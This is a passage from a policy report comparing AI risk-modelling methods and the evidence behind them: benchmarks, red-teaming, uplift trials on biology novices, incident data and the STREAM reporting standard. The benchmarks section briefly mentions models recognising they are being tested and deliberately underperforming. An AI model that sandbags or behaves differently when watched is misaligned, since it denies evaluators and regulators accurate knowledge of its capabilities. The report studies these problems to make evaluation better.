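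The filter has its own node because attack and defence can improve at the same time. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people clicked on 54 per cent of automated, personalised phishing messages, compared with 12 per cent of traditional ones. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25 per cent of phishing messages with no false alarms. If a firm had that detector and it worked equally well on the personalised messages, only about 1.5 per cent of them would get past it and be clicked on. A risk model that left out defences would have shown a large rise in risk. The detector protects only firms that install it, so the network also needs to include how many firms do.

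The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so a single network can't show better filters leading attackers to change their messages and the new messages leading defenders to retrain their filters. Modellers can represent this by repeating the network for successive months, but each repetition needs more probabilities. The probability tables also grow quickly. If each cause has two possible states, a node with two causes needs four rows, and a node with ten causes needs 1,024. Modellers can use a shortcut that needs just one probability per cause, but it assumes that each cause acts independently, and modellers use these networks partly to represent dependence.

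Jackson and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Simple nodes leave out partial successes, companies may exaggerate threats in industry reports to sell products, and someone has to keep revising the network's structure as well as its numbers. They built only small illustrative networks and note that there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities. They prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically needs established historical data. This objection is weaker against Murray and colleagues, because they take their distributions from experts when data are missing, and a network would depend on the same experts.

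### Broad bands for many risks

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) doubt that precise probabilities make sense for events with little or no history. They adapt a technique from nuclear power and aerospace so that assessors choose one band for likelihood and another for severity, each of which may span a factor of ten. According to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, the severity scale runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a matrix combines likelihood and severity into ten risk levels.

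Assessors estimate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the AI system has the capability, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. With illustrative values of 90, 5 and 2 per cent, the result is 0.09 per cent, or roughly one in 1,100. They would record only that the likelihood lies between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

The method covers more risks, but less precisely. Assessors work through a catalogue of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and surroundings, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they imagine the highest plausible level, hold everything else constant, and consider what harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues call this way of choosing scenarios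 systematic but potentially overwhelming. A developer with a few weeks before a release would still have to decide which scenarios to study closely.

Bands can also hide changes in risk. If each band spans a factor of ten, the 3.12-fold rise from $40 million to $124.8 million moves the estimate into the next band, but the same proportional rise from $12 million to about $37 million stays within one band, so the report would show no change. Banded assessment is therefore better for finding serious risks than for tracking whether a new AI model has made a known risk worse.

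### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides the main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and lists "defeaters", which are conditions under which the argument would fail. One template is for arguing that an AI system cannot help with cyberattacks, and it breaks that claim down by attacker, method and target.

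A safety case links evidence to a decision because it must include an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A simulation may put expected damage at $124.8 million, but that figure alone doesn't establish whether to release the AI model or hold it back. A safety case can also use evidence that doesn't fit into any attack scenario, such as mathematical proofs about software or compliance with a safety standard.

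Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because a safety case's authors look for evidence that the system is safe and don't try to map every way it could cause harm. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warns that a convincing argument can hide dangers nobody examined and encourage authors to overlook contrary evidence. She recommends that authors try to show that the system is unsafe. Wisakanto and colleagues add that authors may pick a conveniently narrow setting. A developer might show that its AI model is safe behind the company's filters but leave out what happens if someone steals the model.

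The argument can also fail because of a single weak claim. If a safety case needs ten independent claims and each is 95 per cent certain, the chance that all ten hold is about 60 per cent. Being 95 per cent confident in the conclusion would require about 99.5 per cent confidence in every claim. Touzet and colleagues point out that risk models built from many parts have a similar problem. But a risk model can show the uncertainty as a wide range, while a safety case has to end in a claim that the system is safe enough.

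### How the methods compare

| Method | Question it answers | Data needed | Ease of checking | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario-based simulation | How much yearly damage would these attacks cause with AI? | Attack history, benchmark scores, estimates for every factor | Good where later losses are observable | Misses new attacks and rare, very costly ones |
| Bayesian network | How likely is it that risk has crossed a threshold? | Probabilities for combinations of events, regular updates | Links are easy to inspect, but the threshold may have no past cases | Wrong or outdated links |
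| Banded assessment | Which of many risks need attention? | Rough estimates with written reasons | Reasons are easy to read, but a wide band is hard to disprove | Hides changes within a band |
| Safety case | Is this system safe enough for this use? | Evidence for every claim | Claims are easy to challenge, but omissions are hard to see | Defines the setting too narrowly |

The choice depends partly on the risk. Murray and colleagues note that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, modellers know they must review it. This check works for phishing and ransomware, which happen constantly, although better defences could also keep losses flat. It works poorly for biological attacks, where the lack of recent cases does little more than set an upper limit on the risk, and hardly at all for loss of control. The case for treating simulation as state of the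 art is therefore strongest for cyber risk. For the other two risks, broad bands better reflect what is known.

Bayesian networks also need good data, and Jackson and colleagues consider cyber the most suitable field for them. They point to shipping and the chemical industry as evidence that the networks can work when accidents are rare. But engineers in those industries, like those who model reactors, can list in advance the ways their equipment can fail.

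### Using several models together

Since the methods are suited to different questions, an expert group could accept all four and assign each a task. A developer would use bands to find the serious risks, simulate those with enough data, maintain a network to track those risks between releases, and put the results into a safety case. Touzet and colleagues see the relation between risk models and safety cases in a similar way.

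Combining two methods that address the same risk is harder. Their outputs first need a common form, such as the probability that yearly damage exceeds $100 million. The simulation gives this directly, as the share of its runs above that amount, and the network can use the same amount as its threshold. If the simulation gives 30 per cent and the network gives 10, an average of 20 per cent would hide the disagreement, and no track record justifies giving one method more weight. It is better to report both results and check whether the difference affects the decision. Both are too high if the regulator tolerates a probability of at most 5 per cent. If it tolerates 20 per cent, only the simulation's result is too high, and someone has to find out which input causes the gap.

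Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence if they share inputs. A simulation and a network that depend on the same benchmark and the same ten experts can repeat the same mistake. The group should give at least one method a separate panel of experts or a different kind of evidence.

Risk models often rank safeguards the same way even when their damage estimates are far apart. If one model estimates $124.8 million in damage and another, with a much lower cost per attack, estimates $12.48 million, both models rank a safeguard that halves the success rate above one that cuts attempts by a fifth, because the cost per attack affects both safeguards equally. But the size of the estimate matters when a developer decides whether a safeguard is worth its price. A $10 million safeguard that halves the damage is worth buying under the first model, where it saves $62.4 million, but not under the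 second, where it saves $6.24 million.

Conversely, two risk models can agree exactly on damage and give opposite advice. In the ransomware example with AI, phishing works 50 per cent of the time and the software flaw 20 per cent. A second risk model could swap these figures and still give the same 6 per cent chance of overall success, and so the same damage. Under the original figures, halving the success of phishing helps more, lowering the total to 4 per cent, while fixing the flaw lowers it to 5 per cent. With the figures swapped, fixing the flaw helps more, lowering the total to 2 per cent, while halving the success of phishing lowers it only to 5.5 per cent.

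### The risk of a convenient choice

Accepting several methods lets developers choose the one that suits them. A company could run all of them privately, publish the lowest risk estimate and correctly say that it used a state-of-the-art method. Measure 10.1 of the Code doesn't clearly prevent this. Requiring a single method would make this harder and let the AI Office compare companies directly.

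But if one method were compulsory, every company would miss the same risks, and developers could learn which inputs lower the result. Under the scenario-based method, for example, a company could choose familiar scenarios in which AI makes little difference. The methods are also too new for anyone to know which one should be compulsory.

It is better to allow several methods but stop companies from choosing between them after seeing the results. The expert group could name a default method for each risk, and a company that preferred another would have to run both. Before testing, the company would record its scenarios, baseline and rule for combining the results, and afterwards it would disclose every run. An outside team could then repeat the analysis with its own assumptions. Touzet and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which developers build the risk models, independent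 experts audit them and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

Running two methods takes more time and more experts than running one, which favours the largest companies. Always using the highest estimate would be a mistake, because one badly built risk model could then block a release, and companies would have a reason not to develop risk models that might give alarming results. A high estimate should instead prompt a closer look at its inputs, and the company should have to explain why the high estimate is wrong before relying on a lower one.

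## What benchmarks, uplift studies and incident data can show

A company explaining a surprising risk estimate usually has to defend the evidence behind a few inputs. Most of that evidence comes from benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make an AI model produce something harmful), uplift studies and records of real incidents. Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies mainly inform one of the four factors in a scenario-based risk model, the probability of success. Incident data directly inform the other three factors, but hardly any exist for the rarest attacks.

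### Capability benchmarks

A benchmark whose tasks resemble a step in an attack can help estimate how likely an attacker is to complete that step. Benchmarks can be expensive to build, though they are cheap to run. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks troubleshooting questions about virus experiments, cost $0.4 million. It estimates that LAB-Bench, a broader biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million.

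A benchmark can lose much of its value within months through saturation, when AI models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes worrying models from harmless ones. Companies used to rule out some biological risks by showing that their models did worse than experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. After that, companies could no longer use the test to rule out the risk, but a high score didn't prove that the risk was real.

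Whether it was real depended on construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what its users think it measures. Experts wrote the virology questions in technical language. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the advice by hand. The test may therefore measure an AI model's knowledge well without showing how much the model would help a novice. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that benchmarks should be tailored to particular risk scenarios. They also welcomed more open-ended tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI model to attack.

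Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers leak into an AI model's training data, or when people taking the test can look them up. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions from eight biology benchmarks. A few participants found questions from LAB-Bench and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They kept LAB-Bench because participants had found few of its questions, but asked participants not to look at the answers. Leaked answers can raise scores both with and without AI, so they can hide uplift as well as exaggerate ability.

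Errors in the answer key distort scores too. Suppose the key to a 100-question test is wrong on 20 questions. An AI model that answers everything correctly scores 80. If another model scores 92, it must have given the key's wrong answer at least 12 times, which suggests it had access to the key. Without auditing the key, a developer would conclude the second model was more capable. Correcting the key removes the distortion, but the developer must then rescore older models before comparing them with new ones.

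Developers can also raise scores deliberately by training for the test, which is called gaming. Scores can be too low as well. Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised concerns about evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) also warns of deliberate underperformance, which the Code requires evaluators to guard against. Because scores can be wrong in either direction, a benchmark result is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the model can do. The more dangerous mistake for a regulator is to trust a low score that nobody has checked for underperformance.

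### Red-teaming

Red-teamers aren't limited to questions written in advance, so they can find dangers that a benchmark misses. If they get an AI model to produce a harmful answer, they have shown that its safeguards can fail. Risk modelers can use this result when they estimate the chance that an attacker gets help despite the safeguards.

Red-teaming is weaker evidence of what happens after a model produces harmful content. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these exercises stop as soon as such content appears, so they don't test whether a user could act on it. Red-teamers also rarely check how far the same person would have got with a search engine. Much of the work is private, and the public sees only a short summary with few details of the method.

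If red-teamers get past the safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts, the share of attackers who would succeed could be higher or lower than 30 per cent, because attackers may be less skilled than the testers or may have months instead of days. When red-teamers find no weakness, how reassuring that is depends on how hard they looked. Red-teaming mainly takes specialists' time, and the results can go out of date whenever the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

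### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift study measures what people achieve with AI, so it tests whether they can turn a good answer into a completed task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative public example in biology. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

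Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI models and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

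Participants worked on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

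Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8 per cent succeeding with AI and 55.3 per cent without. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the gap in cell culture was larger and statistically significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent. But that comparison leaves out people who dropped out, which can make the two groups less comparable than random assignment made them.

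There were other signs that AI helped. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But in the DNA task, the AI models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells.

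Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, the researchers estimate a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A risk modeller who multiplied 1.42 by itself for each of the three tasks would get almost a threefold increase, more than double that estimate.

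### No effect, or too small a trial?

Someone who doubts that AI helps novices much can point out that the AI group did slightly worse on the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, even though it had unfiltered models, a well-equipped laboratory and eight weeks to work. The result was also far below what specialists expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of participants would succeed with AI and 12 per cent without.

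Someone more worried can reply that the main result depends on nine people. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and five more would have put the AI group well ahead. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

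A standard formula shows how many people a larger trial would need. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this with a conventional two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The number of people per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 320

The first bracket reflects how much the researchers want to avoid false alarms and missed effects, and the second reflects how much the results vary by chance. The effect size is squared in the denominator, so small effects need much larger trials. A one-sided test like the trial's, which looks only for an improvement, would need about 250 people per group. By the same formula, about 55 per group would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a fivefold increase. The trial was therefore large enough to detect a very large effect but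 too small to detect a moderate one.

Whether the trial is reassuring depends on how large an increase would worry a regulator, so both readings are too general. The 95 per cent interval calculated from the counts runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher. This gives some reassurance to a regulator worried about a ten-point rise, at least for these novices, tasks and AI models, but not to one worried about a doubling, because that would be a rise of 6.6 points, which is within the interval.

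Neither reading shows what would happen outside the trial. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But a real attacker could have more time and become better at using AI. Forty per cent of the AI group, for example, never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment can help an AI model find the fault. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

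Trials like this are slow. METR, which took part in the study, puts the cost at $1.9 million, comparable to that of a major benchmark, but the study also took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Four new frontier AI models came out during the trial, and the models participants started with are now more than a year old. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks companies run on every model. This would work only where a company can tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model and run it themselves.

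### Whether other studies change the picture

Zhang and colleagues found much greater uplift on computer-based biology tasks. They compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, and gave them up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that novices with AI are better biologists than experts.

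The study also had only 57 participants, 10 of whom did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. The lower end of the interval is still well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' findings if AI gives novices the knowledge for a task but much less of the skill to do it by hand. A risk model should therefore use different uplift values for planning and for laboratory work.

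AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. An uplift study measures the user's skill with AI as well as the model's ability, so uplift could grow as people learn to use AI, even if the models stayed the same. Uplift might also be greater for experts, who can recognise a wrong answer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that the evidence on uplift is mixed and that uplift may depend on the user's expertise. METR wants trials with experts to begin soon but expects them to be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success on new research is hard to define.

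*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows that large studies of non-experts are possible. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. They compared an unreleased model against internet access. But the teams were split across four fields and three experimental groups, which left only about 44 per group in each field, fewer than in Hong and colleagues' trial.

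Some developers' own trials are much smaller. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices used the company's Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, another developer's model, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The comparison also can't show how much either model helps beyond internet access alone.

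*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared people using OpenAI's o1 and the internet with people using the internet alone. The pilot was too small to produce a statistically significant result, but by watching participants work, the researchers still identified several points where controls might limit misuse.

There is less evidence on cyber uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of whether AI helps people with harmful tasks, and only one concerns hacking. In that study, 62 volunteers from Meta attempted a security challenge in two stages, and Meta found no significant effect from using AI. When the same people do both stages, researchers have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice.

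Two newer studies examine how people use AI in hacking contests. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses 2,299 chat messages from contestants using an AI assistant, and also tests AI agents working alone. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines how close AI can bring a beginner to the results of entrants in a national challenge. Both can help modellers understand how attackers and AI might divide the work, but neither was designed to measure how much AI improves people's performance.

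These studies show that novices can gain a great deal in planning and other computer work, but none of them repeats the laboratory test with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore still the best guide to hands-on work, though it is getting old.

### A common measure of uplift

These studies are hard to compare because they use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because it doesn't specify how researchers ran a study, what effect they estimated or whether AI helped or hindered.

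Vaccaro and colleagues propose a framework that would make studies easier to compare. Researchers would test people working without AI, AI working alone, and people working with AI. The people without AI would keep their search engines and other ordinary tools. The main result is the harmful capability uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with AI as without it. To find out whether the person contributed anything, researchers also test AI alone. They then divide the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher. In Zhang and colleagues' study, this second ratio would often be below 1.

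Vaccaro and colleagues report that earlier results range from 0.94, where AI users did slightly worse, to 2.5 for people who used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring bioweapons. Only one of the nine evaluations has public data.

Under the framework, researchers would register their plans in advance and recruit enough people for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety. Missing a real danger is worse here than a false alarm, which is the error most behavioural research tries to avoid. To claim safety, researchers would have to set a limit beforehand and show that uplift stays within it, because a non-significant result would not be enough. Hong and colleagues' main result corresponds to a ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The top of that interval is below 5, the limit Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, but would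 exceed a limit of 2.

The ratio can mislead when few people succeed. If nobody succeeds without AI and one person succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has made a new kind of attacker possible, which calls for the closest scrutiny, but in a small trial it could equally be luck. The ratio also doesn't show the absolute size of the change, since rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent and from 10 to 50 per cent both give a ratio of 5. Studies should report both success rates along with the ratio.

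Because participants can't build a real weapon, the framework relies on proxy tasks, like those the Code lists for classified material. The framework suggests accepting a proxy if performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25. That is a low threshold for a decision about catastrophic risk, because the proxy could leave almost three-quarters of the variation in performance on those tasks unexplained.

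Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest keeping up with new AI models by predicting uplift from benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is alarming. This could eventually solve much of the timing problem, but it first requires many comparable trials, and the existing ones differ in their tasks, participants and scoring.

### Incidents and threat intelligence

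Incident databases record known attacks, and threat-intelligence reports describe who carried them out and how. For common crimes such as ransomware, these sources are the best guide to how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much damage they do. Modellers can also use them for backtesting, which means running a risk model on past years and comparing its output with what happened.

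Incident data can show where attackers use AI. Murray and colleagues describe an analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 real AI-powered cyber incidents to choose representative attacks. Experts then identified the bottlenecks, meaning steps that take at least 10 per cent of an attack's resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduced the resources those steps need. This is a good way to decide what to test, but it can't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

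Many incidents never enter the data, and organisations choose which ones to publicise. Jackson and colleagues report that records often lack detail on the tools involved, that AI's contribution is hard to separate from the attacker's, and that damage estimates vary widely between sources. A rise in reported AI attacks might therefore reflect more attacks, better detection or more interest in the subject.

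Existing records take little work to use, while investigating a single attack thoroughly can take a lot. Figures from before AI was widely used remain useful as a baseline for years, but a report on how criminals use AI becomes outdated as quickly as the models they use. As AI becomes routine in crime, recent data on attacks without it will also become scarce. Jackson and colleagues think experiments may then be the only way to measure uplift.

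A lack of past attacks places only a loose upper limit on the risk. If an attack has a constant yearly probability and none occurs in 50 years, the 95 per cent upper limit on that probability is about 6 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 years without an attack.

### From measured uplift to real-world risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how far laboratory uplift would raise the risk of an epidemic. He considers an attack in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus. He supposes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps attackers draw up workable plans. Without further safeguards, the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. His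 90 per cent intervals run from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent before the change and from 0.15 to 13 per cent after it.

A trial could measure only part of what this estimate needs. Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups and makes the following central assumptions:

| Group | People | Able to make the virus, before → after | Attempts per million able people per year, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
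| Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

He also assumes that between a third and two-thirds of attackers would be caught or stopped, depending on the group, and that AI doesn't change these shares. About 20 per cent of attacks would start an epidemic, which would kill around 2.5 million people. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

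In Righetti's simulation, the number of people who could engineer a virus grows 11-fold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold, partly because the PhDs, who are the most likely to try, gain the least in ability. This is also a problem for a single limit on the uplift ratio, because a limit of 5 would allow AI to double the PhDs' success rate, even though he assumes that each capable PhD is several times as likely to attack as anyone else.

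Laboratory trials can do less to check the assumption about intent than any other. Righetti assumes that graduates and others would try twice as often with AI. Calculated from his central values, the risk with AI would be between two-fifths and half lower if they tried no more often than they would without it. Someone who accepted his figures on ability could therefore still reject a large part of his conclusion. The other bottlenecks have a simpler effect. If only 2 per cent of attacks started an epidemic instead of 20, the estimates with and without AI would both be a tenth as large, and AI would still raise the risk sevenfold.

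Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were slightly lower than his, with the risk rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year. This gives his estimates some support, but the reviewers had seen his model and reasoning, so their estimates are not independent of his.

Parry and colleagues' respondents saw a weaker link between uplift and risk than Righetti did. They estimated the risk of any human-caused outbreak, including a laboratory accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate for 2028 would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. A fivefold uplift would slightly more than double the risk. This would happen if a third of the initial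 risk came from attacks that became five times as likely and the rest stayed the same. Righetti's estimate rises more steeply partly because it excludes accidents and other kinds of attacker.

Hong and colleagues' trial gives no sign that mid-2025 models had reached Righetti's ten-point threshold. It is only a loose test of that threshold, because most participants were undergraduates and the tasks imitated only part of the work of making a dangerous virus. Righetti is also a co-author of the trial, so the two sources are not fully independent. Experts who met for the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that even a baseline for measuring uplift is hard to establish, because biological data are uncertain, conditions vary, and much laboratory skill is hard to put into words.

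A company that estimates risk from an uplift trial should therefore state its assumptions about intent and the remaining bottlenecks next to the trial result. A regulator can then replace any assumptions it doubts and see whether the decision changes.

### Which evidence answers which question

| Regulatory question | Evidence that can answer it | Evidence that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI model have a dangerous skill? | A benchmark suited to the scenario, with checks for leaks and underperformance | Incident records from before its release |
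| Can users get past its safeguards? | Red-teaming with effort comparable to an attacker's | A benchmark run without the safeguards |
| Does AI help novices more than the internet does? | A randomised trial with an internet-only group | Red-teaming, or a trial that compares only two AI models |
| Does it help experts? | A trial with experts | A trial with novices |
| Does a new model add to what attackers already have? | A sufficiently large trial that compares it with existing models | A trial that compares it only with the internet |
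| Can the company rule out a doubling of attackers' success? | A trial with a limit set in advance and enough participants | A non-significant result from a small trial |
| How many attackers are there, and how much damage do they do? | Incident data and threat intelligence, for common attacks | Benchmarks and uplift studies |
| How much has AI raised the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened? | A risk model that combines uplift results with stated assumptions, as a rough estimate | Any single source, including the lack of past attacks |

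## Shared standards for reporting and grading evidence

A study can provide the right kind of evidence for a question and still be poor. Experts can write three kinds of standards to help judge its quality. A reporting standard lists what researchers must disclose about a study, a conduct standard sets out how they should run it, and a grading standard sets out how much weight its result deserves. For a trial, a reporting standard would require researchers to state how many people took part, a conduct standard would require them to recruit enough people to detect the smallest effect that matters, and a grading standard would reduce the weight given to the result if too few people took part.

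### Why experts agree on reporting first

Experts can agree to disclose a choice without agreeing on which choice is right. Team A and Team B measured risk from different starting points, but both could accept that every report must name its starting point. A conduct standard would have to pick one starting point or specify when each is suitable. It would also be harder to follow, since recruiting 300 more people takes more work than reporting how many took part. A grading standard requires agreement on even more, such as how closely a laboratory exercise resembles a real attack.

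Government institutes have made progress in roughly this order. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) coordinates the network this year. In February 2026, the members listed eight areas of consensus and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Three of the areas are mainly about reporting. Evaluators should disclose enough for others to repeat their work, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The areas about how to conduct evaluations are more general, such as checking results for errors and designing tests with real-world use in mind.

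The members hadn't settled whether evaluations should use risk models at all. Until they do, they can hardly agree on how far a test result should change a risk estimate. They also hadn't fully agreed on reporting, and were undecided about how flexible report templates should be and what evaluators should keep secret. Canada's institute has since argued for disclosing as much as possible while withholding dangerous datasets and details of how to defeat safeguards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

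### What STREAM asks developers to report

AI developers usually publish a report on their safety tests when they release a new model. These public reports, which are separate from the Model Reports that the Code requires companies to give the AI Office, often leave out basic details of the tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a standard for them in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, not red-teaming or uplift studies.

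STREAM grew out of an earlier checklist by Righetti, one of its co-authors. Three lead authors each wrote a draft and then merged them. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the merged draft. Five people then used a nearly final version to score two published reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response. McCaslin and colleagues describe no vote among the 23 experts, so STREAM reflects wide consultation but not a measured consensus.

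It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Main things a report must state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which capability and threat the test concerns, which scores would show that the danger is present or absent, and a sample question with its answer |
| Construction and grading | Number and format of questions, how the authors made and checked the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
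| Elicitation | Exact version of the AI model, which safeguards were on, and the prompts, tools and effort used to bring out its abilities |
| Performance | Average or best score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Size, qualifications and scores of the human comparison group, or the reason for having none |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what results would have changed it, a forecast for future models, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements |

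A report earns 1 point for each criterion it fully satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies, and 0 for the rest. For example, it earns half a point for stating whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For the full point, it must also give the range of scores that would count, justify that range, and say whether the evaluators chose it before or after the test. These details make it harder for a company to change the range after seeing the score.

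The report itself must include the information, even if the benchmark's designers have published it elsewhere. A company may leave out sensitive details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and that body confirms the relevant facts.

### How well developers' reports comply

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, and counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23. Sixteen of the 23 were partly or fully satisfied in at least one report, and eight of those 16 were fully satisfied in at least one.

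Individual evaluations did much worse. OpenAI's account of one biology benchmark at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, and its account of another met only 8 of 22. Anthropic's highest-scoring evaluation met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. No report met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, fully described elicitation, or specified which results would have changed its conclusions.

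Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI gave o3 an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. Even so, a reader who didn't know how much easier the format was could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

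Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

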